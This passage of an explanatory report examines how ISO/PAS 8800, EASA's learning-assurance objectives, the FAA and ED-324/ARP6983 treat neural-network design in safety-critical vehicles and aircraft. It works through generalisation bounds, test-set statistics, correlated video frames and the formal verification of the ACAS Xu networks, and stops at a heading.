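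Skoglund and colleagues tested how faulty sensor readings affect the network's estimates. The network receives each reading as a 64-bit number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each of the three inputs, they fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1, from the third bit to the last, and measured how far the estimates moved under each of the resulting 372 faults. The most important faults were in the exponent, the group of bits that sets a number's scale. For example, fixing the eleventh bit at 1 turns a voltage reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which disturbed the estimates noticeably once the charge fell below about 44 per cent. Voltage faults caused the largest errors overall and temperature faults the smallest, although fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs. They conclude that the network's internal weighting makes its behaviour hard to predict from the input data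 alone.

The experiment shows how sensitive this network is but provides less information about the hazard. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction, so the results do not separate estimates that are too low, which they consider the most dangerous, from those that are too high. They also compared the disturbed estimates with the network's undisturbed ones rather than with the battery's true charge. They mainly propose a simple conventional monitor to block unsafe estimates, but they left testing it to future work.

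The developers did not have to justify a particular number of layers or weights in either application. In both, they used a network designed by someone else and relied on its record and their own tests.

### The revision

ISO has already decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800. The Serbian national catalogue shows it at stage 90.92, "to be revised", since 10 February 2026. ISO first planned to split it into two parts that would remain Publicly Available Specifications, but the catalogue marks both as abandoned. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* reached that status on 16 March.

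On 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for two full International Standards to replace the current document. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements and the life cycle for any AI technology, and leave refinements for methods such as machine learning to later parts. Part 2 will therefore probably contain even less about networks than the current document, and any rules on network design would have to go into a later part. ISO projects often take about three years, so the first two parts may not appear until 2029.

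Two technical reports may help sooner. DIN, the German standards body, lists *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* as ISO projects, and work on both began on 2 June 2026. Technical reports are informative and do not set requirements, but agreed metrics would give developers and assessors a common basis for deciding whether a network's measures are sufficient.

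ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, but it is unclear how fully it will address trained models. For now, ISO's own adaptation of its software rules to machine learning is in the informative Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800.

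## What do aviation authorities now ask about a network's design?

EASA's guidance mentions more individual network features than ISO/PAS 8800 does. Its Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, has numbered objectives on the model's structure, activation functions, learning algorithm and complexity. None of these objectives sets a limit, but the developer has to describe each choice, justify it and measure the result.

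The Concept Paper has no legal force of its own. In the first issue, EASA wrote that the paper's objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but that the agency might refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle one question in one project. EASA has since applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which bind the manufacturer. An objective worded with "should" can therefore become compulsory for a particular aircraft.

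### From a V to a W

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite its definition as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be sufficiently robust.

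The V-model has no step for training, so EASA adds a second V to form a W. In the first V, the developer works down from requirements to data and training, then back up to verify the trained model. In the second, the developer turns that model into software or hardware for the aircraft, then verifies this version, which EASA calls the inference model. The developer runs the same test images through the network after training and again after implementation.

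Each objective has a code. DA objectives cover planning and requirements, DM covers data, LM covers learning and IMP covers implementation.

### Requirements and data

Suppose a company wants to certify a network that reads airport signs, like the one Dmitriev and colleagues built. Under DA-01, the company describes its whole learning assurance process. Under DA-02, it writes down the safety, functional, operational, security and interface requirements. DA-03 covers the operational design domain, including conditions that matter only to the network, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. These limits may be stricter than the aircraft's own, so the aircraft might fly in weather in which the sign reader must stay off.

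DA-06 requires a preliminary architecture of the "AI/ML constituent", meaning the model or models and the data processing around them. A footnote distinguishes this from the model's own architecture. For the sign reader, the company would draw the camera input, the resizing step, the network and the output check, and leave the network's layers until later.

The data objectives restrict how developers can choose a network, though they hardly mention the network itself. DM-06 requires three separate data sets, one for adjusting the weights (training), one for comparing candidate designs (validation) and one for judging the chosen design (test). EASA warns that changing the data or the learning settings after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new, independent one. Trial and error, which the engineers at the Swedish workshops described as normal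 practice, may therefore require new test data once the test set is in use.

DM-07 requires developers to verify the data, including its completeness. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each operating condition into sections and count the examples in every combination of sections. Five conditions with ten sections each already give 100,000 combinations. EASA adds that completeness needs to be assessed case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

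### Describing the network before training

The questions about design come mainly in LM-01 and LM-02. The developer must answer both in the planning documents.

| Design choice | Objective | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and connections | LM-01 | The computational graph, which shows every operation and how data flows between them |
| Model family | LM-02, LM-07-SL | How the developer selected it, with estimates of bias and variance |
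| Activation functions | LM-02 | The functions chosen and how the developer selected them |
| Learning algorithm | LM-02, LM-11 | The algorithm, and an analysis of how stable its results are |
| Loss function | LM-02 | The link between the loss and the performance metrics |
| Hyperparameters and starting weights | LM-02 | The settings and the method for initialising the weights |
| Pruning or rounding after training | LM-06 | The effect on the model's behaviour or performance |
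| Final model | LM-15 | A description from which implementation can start |

"SL" marks an objective that applies only to supervised learning. LM-02 also requires the developer to consider how explainable the model is, and to set acceptable levels for its bias, variance, robustness and stability. EASA leaves those levels to the applicant because they generally depend on how the model is used. It does not list acceptable activation functions or model families. One team could choose ReLU because it trains quickly and another could choose a smoother function, and both could satisfy LM-02 if they documented their reasons.

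The Concept Paper also addresses the problem of tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, which stopped Dmitriev and colleagues at DAL C. EASA accepts that requirements produced under LM-01, LM-02 and LM-04 may not trace to higher-level requirements, and treats any that do not as derived requirements, an existing category in DO-178C. DA-08 and DA-09 require evidence that the developer validated these derived requirements and passed them to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment.

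This makes the paperwork possible, but reviewers may not learn much from the safety review. EASA wants them to work out which function each derived requirement supports. A requirement such as "use ReLU after every convolution" supports the whole sign reader, and a safety engineer has no obvious way to tell whether a different activation function would make a dangerous misreading less likely.

### Bias and variance

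LM-07-SL comes closest to a rule about a network's size. It requires the developer to account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing the model family and to show that training is reproducible.

Bias is the error that a type of network makes on average, whichever sample of data it learns from, often because it is too simple for the task. Variance is how much its answer changes when developers train it on a different sample. If *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the network's estimate and E means the average over many trainings, then

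E[(*ŷ* − *y*)²] = (E[*ŷ*] − *y*)² + Var(*ŷ*)

The first term on the right is the square of the bias. Suppose a sign is 12 metres away, and a team trains networks of three sizes, each on three different samples of photographs. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Network | Distance estimates (metres) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.8, 14.0, 14.2 | 2 | 0.03 | 4.03 |
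| Medium | 12.5, 13.0, 13.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Large | 10.0, 12.0, 14.0 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The large network is right on average, but its answer depends heavily on which photographs it learned from. The small one gives nearly the same wrong answer whatever it learned from. EASA advises choosing a family complex enough to keep bias low without making variance high. Developers usually pick the model with the lowest error on the validation set, which here would be the medium one. EASA also lets them choose a simpler model with more bias if it still meets the performance requirements, since simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better. If the sign reader only had to be accurate to within 2.5 metres, the small network would qualify. Salay and Czarnecki's rule MLMS1 would go further by making the more interpretable model the default.

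EASA suggests estimating the two quantities with methods such as k-fold sampling. The developer divides the data into, for example, five parts, trains the network five times with a different part left out each time, and compares the results. For complex models, EASA also recommends regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Regularisation may be unnecessary when there is much more data than parameters, but for a network the size of VGG-16 that would mean far more than 138 million examples.

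LM-08 then requires the developer to confirm that the chosen model's bias and variance meet the levels set under LM-02. The method EASA anticipates is weak because it uses only the error on the training data, taking the mean as bias and the statistical variance as variance. A network that had memorised its training photographs would score zero on both and could still misread most new signs. The developer would discover this only from the test set, under LM-09.

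### From the trained model to the aircraft

The remaining LM objectives mostly concern behaviour. The developer records the training curves (LM-05) and measures performance on the test set (LM-09). The developer also tests the model against its requirements and shows by analysis that the test cases cover all of them (LM-10). LM-12 covers small disturbances such as sensor noise, and LM-13 covers adverse conditions, inputs from outside the design domain, and adversarial cases built to make the model fail. LM-04 and LM-14 concern generalisation bounds, which EASA admits are often too loose to be useful for large networks. None of the 15 LM objectives requires neuron coverage.

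LM-11 addresses part of an objection Salay and colleagues raised in 2017, that retraining can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. It requires the developer to analyse the effect of small changes in the training data, the starting weights or the settings. If ten retrained sign readers all read the same signs correctly, that is good evidence of stable learning, even if their weights are completely different.

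The IMP objectives cover moving the trained model to the aircraft's computer. IMP-01 requires the developer to set limits on memory and worst-case running time, and a tolerance for differences between the trained and installed models. These limits can affect the design, since the developer may have to prune a network that is too slow. Any optimisation that changes the network's behaviour has to go back through learning verification.

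Under IMP-05, EASA expects existing guidance, including AMC 20-115D and therefore DO-178C, to be largely sufficient for the code itself. In effect, DO-178C would govern the loops that multiply and add, and the LM objectives would govern the weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel divided the work similarly when they put training before the software process. EASA expects graphics processors and similar chips to need new guidance, however, because their timing is hard to predict and tasks can interfere with each other in complicated ways. Under IMP-06 to IMP-11, the developer verifies the installed version of the network, including whether it still matches the trained one.

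### A duty to explain

Little of this is design guidance like the tables in Part 6 of ISO 26262. An assessor could reject an application because the developer gave no reason for choosing the model family or because the network performed badly in fog, but would have no objective to cite against a network merely for having 16 layers instead of eight. LM-07-SL warns against excessive complexity, but it defines excess by the measured result.

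The duty to explain is still useful, because a developer who has to set acceptable levels of robustness in the planning documents will find it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. But EASA expects developers to keep changing the settings, or even the type of model, until performance is good enough, so the reason for many design choices will be that the chosen version scored best on the validation set. No LM objective explicitly requires a record of rejected designs. Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, read EASA's paper as requiring developers to document how they produced each version, which is close to what Aravantinos and Diehl proposed in 2018.

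NASA's list of evidence, by Agogino and colleagues, treats design in a similar way. It covers only feedforward networks, in which information flows from input to output, with weights that stay fixed after offline training on labelled examples. Its six headings are system and operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. Under architecture, confidence in the model's structure depends on verifying that the trained model meets its requirements and the constraints developers set when selecting and tuning it. Agogino and colleagues describe model development as "systematized and partially mechanized trial and error".

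They also suggest using more interpretable types of model where possible. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, bases its output on the training examples most similar to the new input, so an inspector can look at those examples. Such models can usually handle only limited problems, but a developer can attach one to the end of a deep network. In the sign reader, convolutional layers would turn each photograph into a short list of numbers, and the last step would compare that list with those of stored photographs. If the system mistook a holding-position sign for a taxiway sign, an engineer could see which stored photographs had led to the mistake, but not why the convolutional layers had given them similar numbers to the new photograph.

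The NASA memorandum does not discuss how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk. It is meant to inform the FAA and the standards committees, so it imposes no requirements on developers.

### The European rules are still proposals

EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for rules on AI, on 10 November 2025. The main change from the Concept Paper is that the proposal's specifications would apply to everyone within their scope, while the paper's objectives are applied to developers project by project. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped write the specifications included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, and the consultation was due to close in February 2026.

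EASA describes the framework as "generic" (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The framework will probably have little direct effect on a company that wants to certify an aircraft until the second proposal applies it to each field of aviation.

EASA does not appear to have finished either proposal. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention the outcome of the consultation or a second proposal. An applicant in late 2026 therefore probably still has to work with the numbered objectives in the Concept Paper, as applied through special conditions.

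EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. It also covers more automated systems that may operate with no person present. EASA mentions no new limits on a network's layers or size in its announcement.

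### What ED-324/ARP6983 will cover

The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, after a second ballot in March. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a EUROCAE consultation had just opened. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for WG-114, the European half of the joint committee, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish the supporting information and worked examples by the end of June 2027, so the first users may have to work without them for six months.

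The August 2025 slides describe the seventh draft, which the committee could still change. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only when the hazard assessment gives DAL C or lower. It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. A later issue will add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

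The draft applies the W-shaped process to a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need, which the developer assesses as a single unit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the process includes data management, model design, validation and verification, after which the developer returns to the existing standards for software and hardware. The slides describe the approach as performance-based because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That seems too strong, because two sign readers could both be 99 per cent accurate while one makes random errors and the other fails on every holding-position sign in snow. The thresholds would reveal that difference only if somebody had written one for that case.

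EASA sets similar limits and will initially accept machine learning only below DAL B. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper admits supervised learning and, at DAL D, unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, although Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as accepting only supervised learning. They also report that EASA worried the standard would arrive too late to support its rule-making, and the delay of at least six months makes this more likely.

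### The FAA's interest in the finished model

The FAA has a different objection to ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the emphasis on the development process rather than on the model that ends up in the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
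- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- the level of statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness, or whether the data cover all the valid inputs

None of the six covers layers, activation functions or the learning algorithm, so a developer could provide evidence on all of them without explaining why the network has a given number of layers. EASA would want most of the same measurements, under objectives such as LM-09, LM-12 and DM-07, but it would also want the developer to explain the design. The difference is smaller in practice than the documents suggest, since Collins gave the FAA an overview of its network's architecture for its cruising-altitude function. The FAA and EASA both want models that do not learn in service, and both want to start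 with less critical functions.

The FAA's research has not yet produced a list comparable to EASA's. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and ended before the first SAE ballot on ED-324 closed.

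For networks, the FAA's emphasis on the finished model is probably the sounder of the two. Nobody has shown that documenting an activation function makes failures rarer, whereas measuring error or sensitivity at least describes the network that will be used in flight. But a measurement depends on the quality of its data, and no test set is large enough for very rare failures, which is why DO-178C relies on process evidence. Until the two authorities agree on a standard, a company seeking approval on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare its case twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

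## Can a network's size and form guarantee its behaviour on new inputs?

A developer can measure how often a sign reader is wrong on a test set, but passengers depend on how it handles new photographs. Reviewers cannot predict that by reading the network's weights, so EASA asks for a generalisation bound in its learning assurance objectives. This is a limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the data used to build or test it. If developers could calculate a useful bound from a network's architecture, the architecture would count as evidence of safety, and standards would have a good reason to regulate it.

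### The guarantee EASA has in mind

The request grew out of joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autopilot software. EASA called their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a "first major step" in defining learning assurance. One of its main questions was whether a developer could give performance guarantees for a neural network. Safety engineers need such guarantees because they assess an aircraft by combining the failure probabilities of its parts, and a network's score on one set of photographs doesn't establish its failure probability.

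Daedalean then applied the ideas to a camera-based landing system in a project with the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, write a typical guarantee as

P(*E*_out − *E*_in < ε) > 1 − δ

Here *E*_in is the model's average error on the development data and *E*_out is its average error on the inputs it will receive in operation. The tolerance ε limits the gap between them, and δ limits the probability that, by chance, the development data are misleading enough for the gap to exceed ε. Suppose a sign reader misreads 2 per cent of its development photographs, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. It will then misread fewer than 3 per cent of new signs, unless the developer happened to collect misleading data, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

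A guarantee about new inputs holds only if the development data and the operational inputs come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of scene in the same proportions. For example, a bound calculated from clear-weather photographs does not apply to photographs taken in snow. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call this match an essential prerequisite in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the sequel to the 2020 report.

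CoDANN distinguishes two ways to find ε. Complexity bounds use the training data and the model's complexity, so they depend on the network's architecture. Test-set bounds use only the model's score on data held back from training. Balduzzi and colleagues compare complexity bounds to static analysis, which checks ordinary software without running it, and test-set bounds to software testing.

### How much an architecture could memorise

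The classical measure of complexity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that a type of model can sort into two classes in every possible way, if its weights can take any values.

A straight line can separate dots on a sheet of paper into two groups. Three dots in a triangle can be labelled "yes" or "no" in eight ways, and for each one some line puts the yeses on one side and the noes on the other. No set of four dots can be separated under every labelling. If they form a square, for example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of a straight line on paper is therefore three.

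A neural network's VC dimension depends on its architecture and not on what it has learned, because the definition allows any weights. If it is high, the network could memorise a large training set and still know nothing about new inputs. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain that the theory relates a system's complexity to the number of examples it needs for learning. In one standard form, for *n* training examples and VC dimension *d*, the gap between the two error rates is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

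√((8*d* ln(2e*n*/*d*) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / *n*)

Suppose *d* and *n* are both 1,000,000 and δ is 0.05. The first term under the root is 8,000,000 × ln(5.44), or about 13.5 million, and the second is about 35. Dividing their sum by *n* gives about 13.5, and the square root of that is about 3.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 3.7 on the gap gives the developer no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. With the same *d*, the developer would need about 44 million examples to bring the bound below 1 and about 8.6 billion to bring it down to 0.1.

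Real networks are often too large for a VC bound to give a guarantee. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers, with an extra factor that rises slowly with the number of weights. VGG-16 has 138 million weights in 16 layers, which gives about 2.2 billion before that factor, and its developers trained it on about 1.3 million photographs. The bound is better for small, shallow networks, since halving either the weights or the layers roughly halves the VC dimension, but a network thousands of times too large for the bound would still be far too large after halving.

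### Why large networks do better than that

Balduzzi and colleagues note that deep networks consistently generalise very well in practice, even though they usually have more parameters than training examples, which would suggest overfitting. A generalisation bound based on the architecture alone is loose because it has to cover every set of weights the architecture allows, including very bad ones.

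If a developer randomly shuffles labels such as "pedestrian" among a million photographs, a large enough network can still memorize them, but it will do no better than guessing on new photographs. The same network trained on the correct labels may do very well. The architecture, number of examples and training error are the same in both cases, so a bound on the error on new photographs that depends only on those three has to be loose enough to hold for the network trained on shuffled labels.

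A tighter bound therefore needs information about the weights found in training. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett showed in the 1990s that if a large network with small weights has a small error on its training examples, its performance on new ones depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, argues that the training algorithm plays a key role because it tends towards simpler solutions even without explicit instructions to do so.

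These explanations are plausible, but they are not much help to someone writing design guidance, because a developer can count the layers before training but can only measure the trained weights afterwards. Some measures based on the size of the weights can also mislead, because they give worse values for networks that generalise better.

### Bounds below 100 per cent

Since 2017, researchers have found some complexity bounds that are not vacuous. *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting* (2023) describes how Dziugaite and Roy bound the average error of networks drawn at random from a range of similar weights, then search for the range that gives the smallest bound. They used this method on networks with up to a few million weights, trained on tens of thousands of images of handwritten digits. However, an aircraft would carry one particular network, and a guarantee about the average of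 many similar ones does not automatically apply to it.

Other researchers use compression. If a developer can compress a network into a much shorter description without making it much less accurate, the network cannot have memorised much, so its effective complexity is lower than the number of weights suggests. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhou and others that did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The resulting bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5 per cent, while the network scored 65 per cent on held-out photographs. The bound is not vacuous, because guessing would give 0.1 per cent, but it is far too weak to certify a system that reads road signs.

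Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using test-set bounds to predict performance and complexity bounds to check for overfitting or an unnecessarily complex architecture. This division seems reasonable, although they ran out of time to do the complexity check themselves.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA then paid for a two-year project to test such methods on aviation problems, and planned to use the results to complete its means of compliance for machine learning. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the work. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarised it in May 2024. Its conclusions do not commit EASA.

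They selected several generalisation bounds, tried them on small models and small datasets, and then applied them to three uses:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of 10 per cent of words wrong
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy
- avoiding collisions between a drone and other aircraft, where the network has to reproduce a set of lookup tables

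For moderately sized networks, the bounds on the gap were precise enough to give confidence that the behaviour seen on the test data would continue, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so the team could not draw general conclusions from any one method. The summary does not give the number of weights at which the bounds stop working, so a developer can't use it to choose a small enough network.

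Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely answers for each output. They note that the bounds also depend on assumptions about data quality. Size and form can therefore support a guarantee for some small networks, but not yet for deep image networks, where a guarantee is most needed.

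### A guarantee that ignores the architecture

A test-set bound needs much less theory. If a network's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it classifies all *n* independent test images correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if a network makes no mistakes on *n* independent images, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*.

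To support a claim of one error in a million, the developer needs about 3 million independent images and no errors. With one error, the number rises to about 4.7 million. The calculation is the same for VGG-16, a network with ten weights and a hand-written program. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this makes test-set bounds simple to apply, but that the bounds prove generalisation without explaining it. The bounds also give no basis for preferring one architecture to another, apart from the test results.

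The airworthiness rule on catastrophic failures is usually read as requiring fewer than one failure in a billion flight hours. To meet it, a company would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, an impractical total equal to more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Balduzzi and colleagues worked out a test-set guarantee for their landing system. Its network takes an image of the runway and estimates six quantities, such as the position of the vanishing point, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. They divided each error by the predicted uncertainty. They calculated that with a million test images, the true average of these scaled errors would be within about 0.03 of the measured average for each quantity. The chance that any of their guarantees failed would be one in ten million.

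The calculation was an illustration, since they did not have a million test images. They assumed "optimistically" that such a set would give the same results as their much smaller validation set. They also left out one runway where the errors were biased, probably because the training data had too few similar examples. That is understandable in an illustration, but an approved system might well have to land on a runway like that one. The formula also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, but their plots show that the fit is worst for the largest errors, which are the most likely to cause an accident.

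Collecting and labelling a million images is feasible for a large company. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that this would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, recorded at six frames a second, and about six weeks of labelling by 20 people. At 30 frames a second, nine hours of flight would be enough, but they warn that the images would be less diverse.

### Why video frames count for less

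The 3/*n* rule assumes that each image is drawn independently from everything the system might see. Two frames taken a sixth of a second apart show the same runway in almost the same light and from almost the same angle. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next, so the second frame adds very little evidence.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept that errors may be correlated for this reason, but also give a reason why they may not be. A network sometimes fails because of a small quirk in one image and recovers in the next, although the two look almost identical. Developers have to measure which effect is stronger. The usual method is to calculate ρ(*t*), the correlation between errors *t* frames apart, and then

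τ = 1 + 2(ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …)

An average error estimated from *n* correlated frames is about as precise as one estimated from *n*/τ independent frames, where τ grows with the correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring frames, 0.81 between frames two apart, and so on, then τ is 19, and a million frames are equivalent to about 53,000 independent ones.

Errors that last for a whole approach reduce the effective number of samples much further. If the runway is in view for 70 seconds on each approach, 46 hours of video covers about 2,400 approaches. In the worst case each approach counts as one sample, and a test with no errors supports an error rate of about one in 800 rather than one in 330,000. Many of those approaches may also be to the same few runways. Flying to more airports in more kinds of weather would therefore strengthen a test-set guarantee more than recording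 more frames at each one.

### From wrong images to accidents

A car or aircraft rarely acts on a single image, so an error rate per frame is not an accident rate. Galibert and colleagues similarly object that standard metrics such as precision and recall measure only a model's technical performance. A 95 per cent accuracy, they argue, also does not show how the other 5 per cent of results are distributed.

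The same error can also have very different consequences. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the landing system's guidance function DAL C when it advises a pilot and DAL A when the aircraft lands itself, even though the network is the same in both cases.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) offers a way to connect the two levels, starting from the aircraft and working down to the network. Its example, adapted from a design by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that looks for "No Entry" signs as an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

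The camera provides 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing it altogether is

C(12,7) *p*⁷(1 − *p*)⁵ + C(12,8) *p*⁸(1 − *p*)⁴ + … + *p*¹²

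where C(12,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which would bring the probability of missing a sign down to about 1 in 20,000. So a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten could still be good enough for the system.

Pai then uses the difference between 0.124 and 0.1 to calculate the size of the dataset. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent images needed to estimate an error rate to within ε:

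*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012, half the difference, and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 images for one network chosen in advance. If the developer compared 100 candidates on the same images, they would have to divide δ among them, and the number would rise to about 42,400. If the developer redesigned the network after seeing the results, the formula would no longer apply, which is why EASA then expects a new test set.

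The weak point is again the assumption that the images are independent. If snow covers half of the sign, the network may miss it in all 12 images. Suppose it did this for one sign in ten and read the others perfectly. It would still meet the requirement of 0.1 per image, but the system would miss 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for checking them. Developers must therefore test the network, and the system that contains it, on real sequences of images.

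That test is much larger than the one for single images. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no misses, to support a limit of 2 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At 12 images each, that is 180,000 images. If the 26,393 images came in sequences of 12, they would cover only about 2,200 encounters.

Pai's method covers only cases where a sign is present, so it sets no limit on false alarms. He says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. A missed sign is not in itself an accident, because the pilot is also looking out of the window, so the safety assessment classes the failure as minor. Without the pilot, the same calculation would have to start from a much lower limit on failures.

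Some of this work has informed the committee writing ED-324/ARP6983, but authorities have not yet chosen a method. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

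## Can a network be designed so that its safety can be proved?

Test results and generalisation bounds leave some chance of error on new inputs. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, however rare. Researchers have produced such proofs for a few networks, mostly small ones. The best-known are a family of networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

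### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its engineers computed a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the program looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores need hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, and a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

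A neural network can approximate the table in much less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with seven inputs: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers chose a set of values for each of the last two inputs and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU units, and produces five scores, for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

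Such a network has 13,305 weights, including biases, so all 45 have about 600,000. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 MB, which agrees with Katz and colleagues' figure of less than 3 MB. The developers split the job among 45 networks to make each lookup faster, but this also made proofs easier, because a verifier only has to handle 300 ReLU units at a time.

### Two ReLU units, four cases

A verifier proves a property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the stated range that breaks the property, and showing that none exists. ReLU units make this difficult because each one behaves differently depending on whether it is on or off.

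Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input *x* and two ReLU units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

They misread even this network of two ReLU units, describing its output as always identical to its input. That is true only when *x* is not negative. For *x* = −1, the output is 1.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Once the verifier has fixed which units are on, the network is an ordinary linear formula:

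| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | *x* |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in all four cases, so the property holds for every number in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody could test.

A verifier can often avoid checking every case by working with ranges. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, so the verifier splits on the first unit. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit must output 0. If *x* is at most 0, the first unit must output 0. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property with two cases instead of four.

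A network with *n* units can have up to 2^*n* cases to check, or 2^300 for an ACAS Xu network, so each extra unit can double the work. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. They proved this by building ReLU networks that check logical formulas. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)) equals 1 if at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve a large class of logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

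### What Reluplex proved

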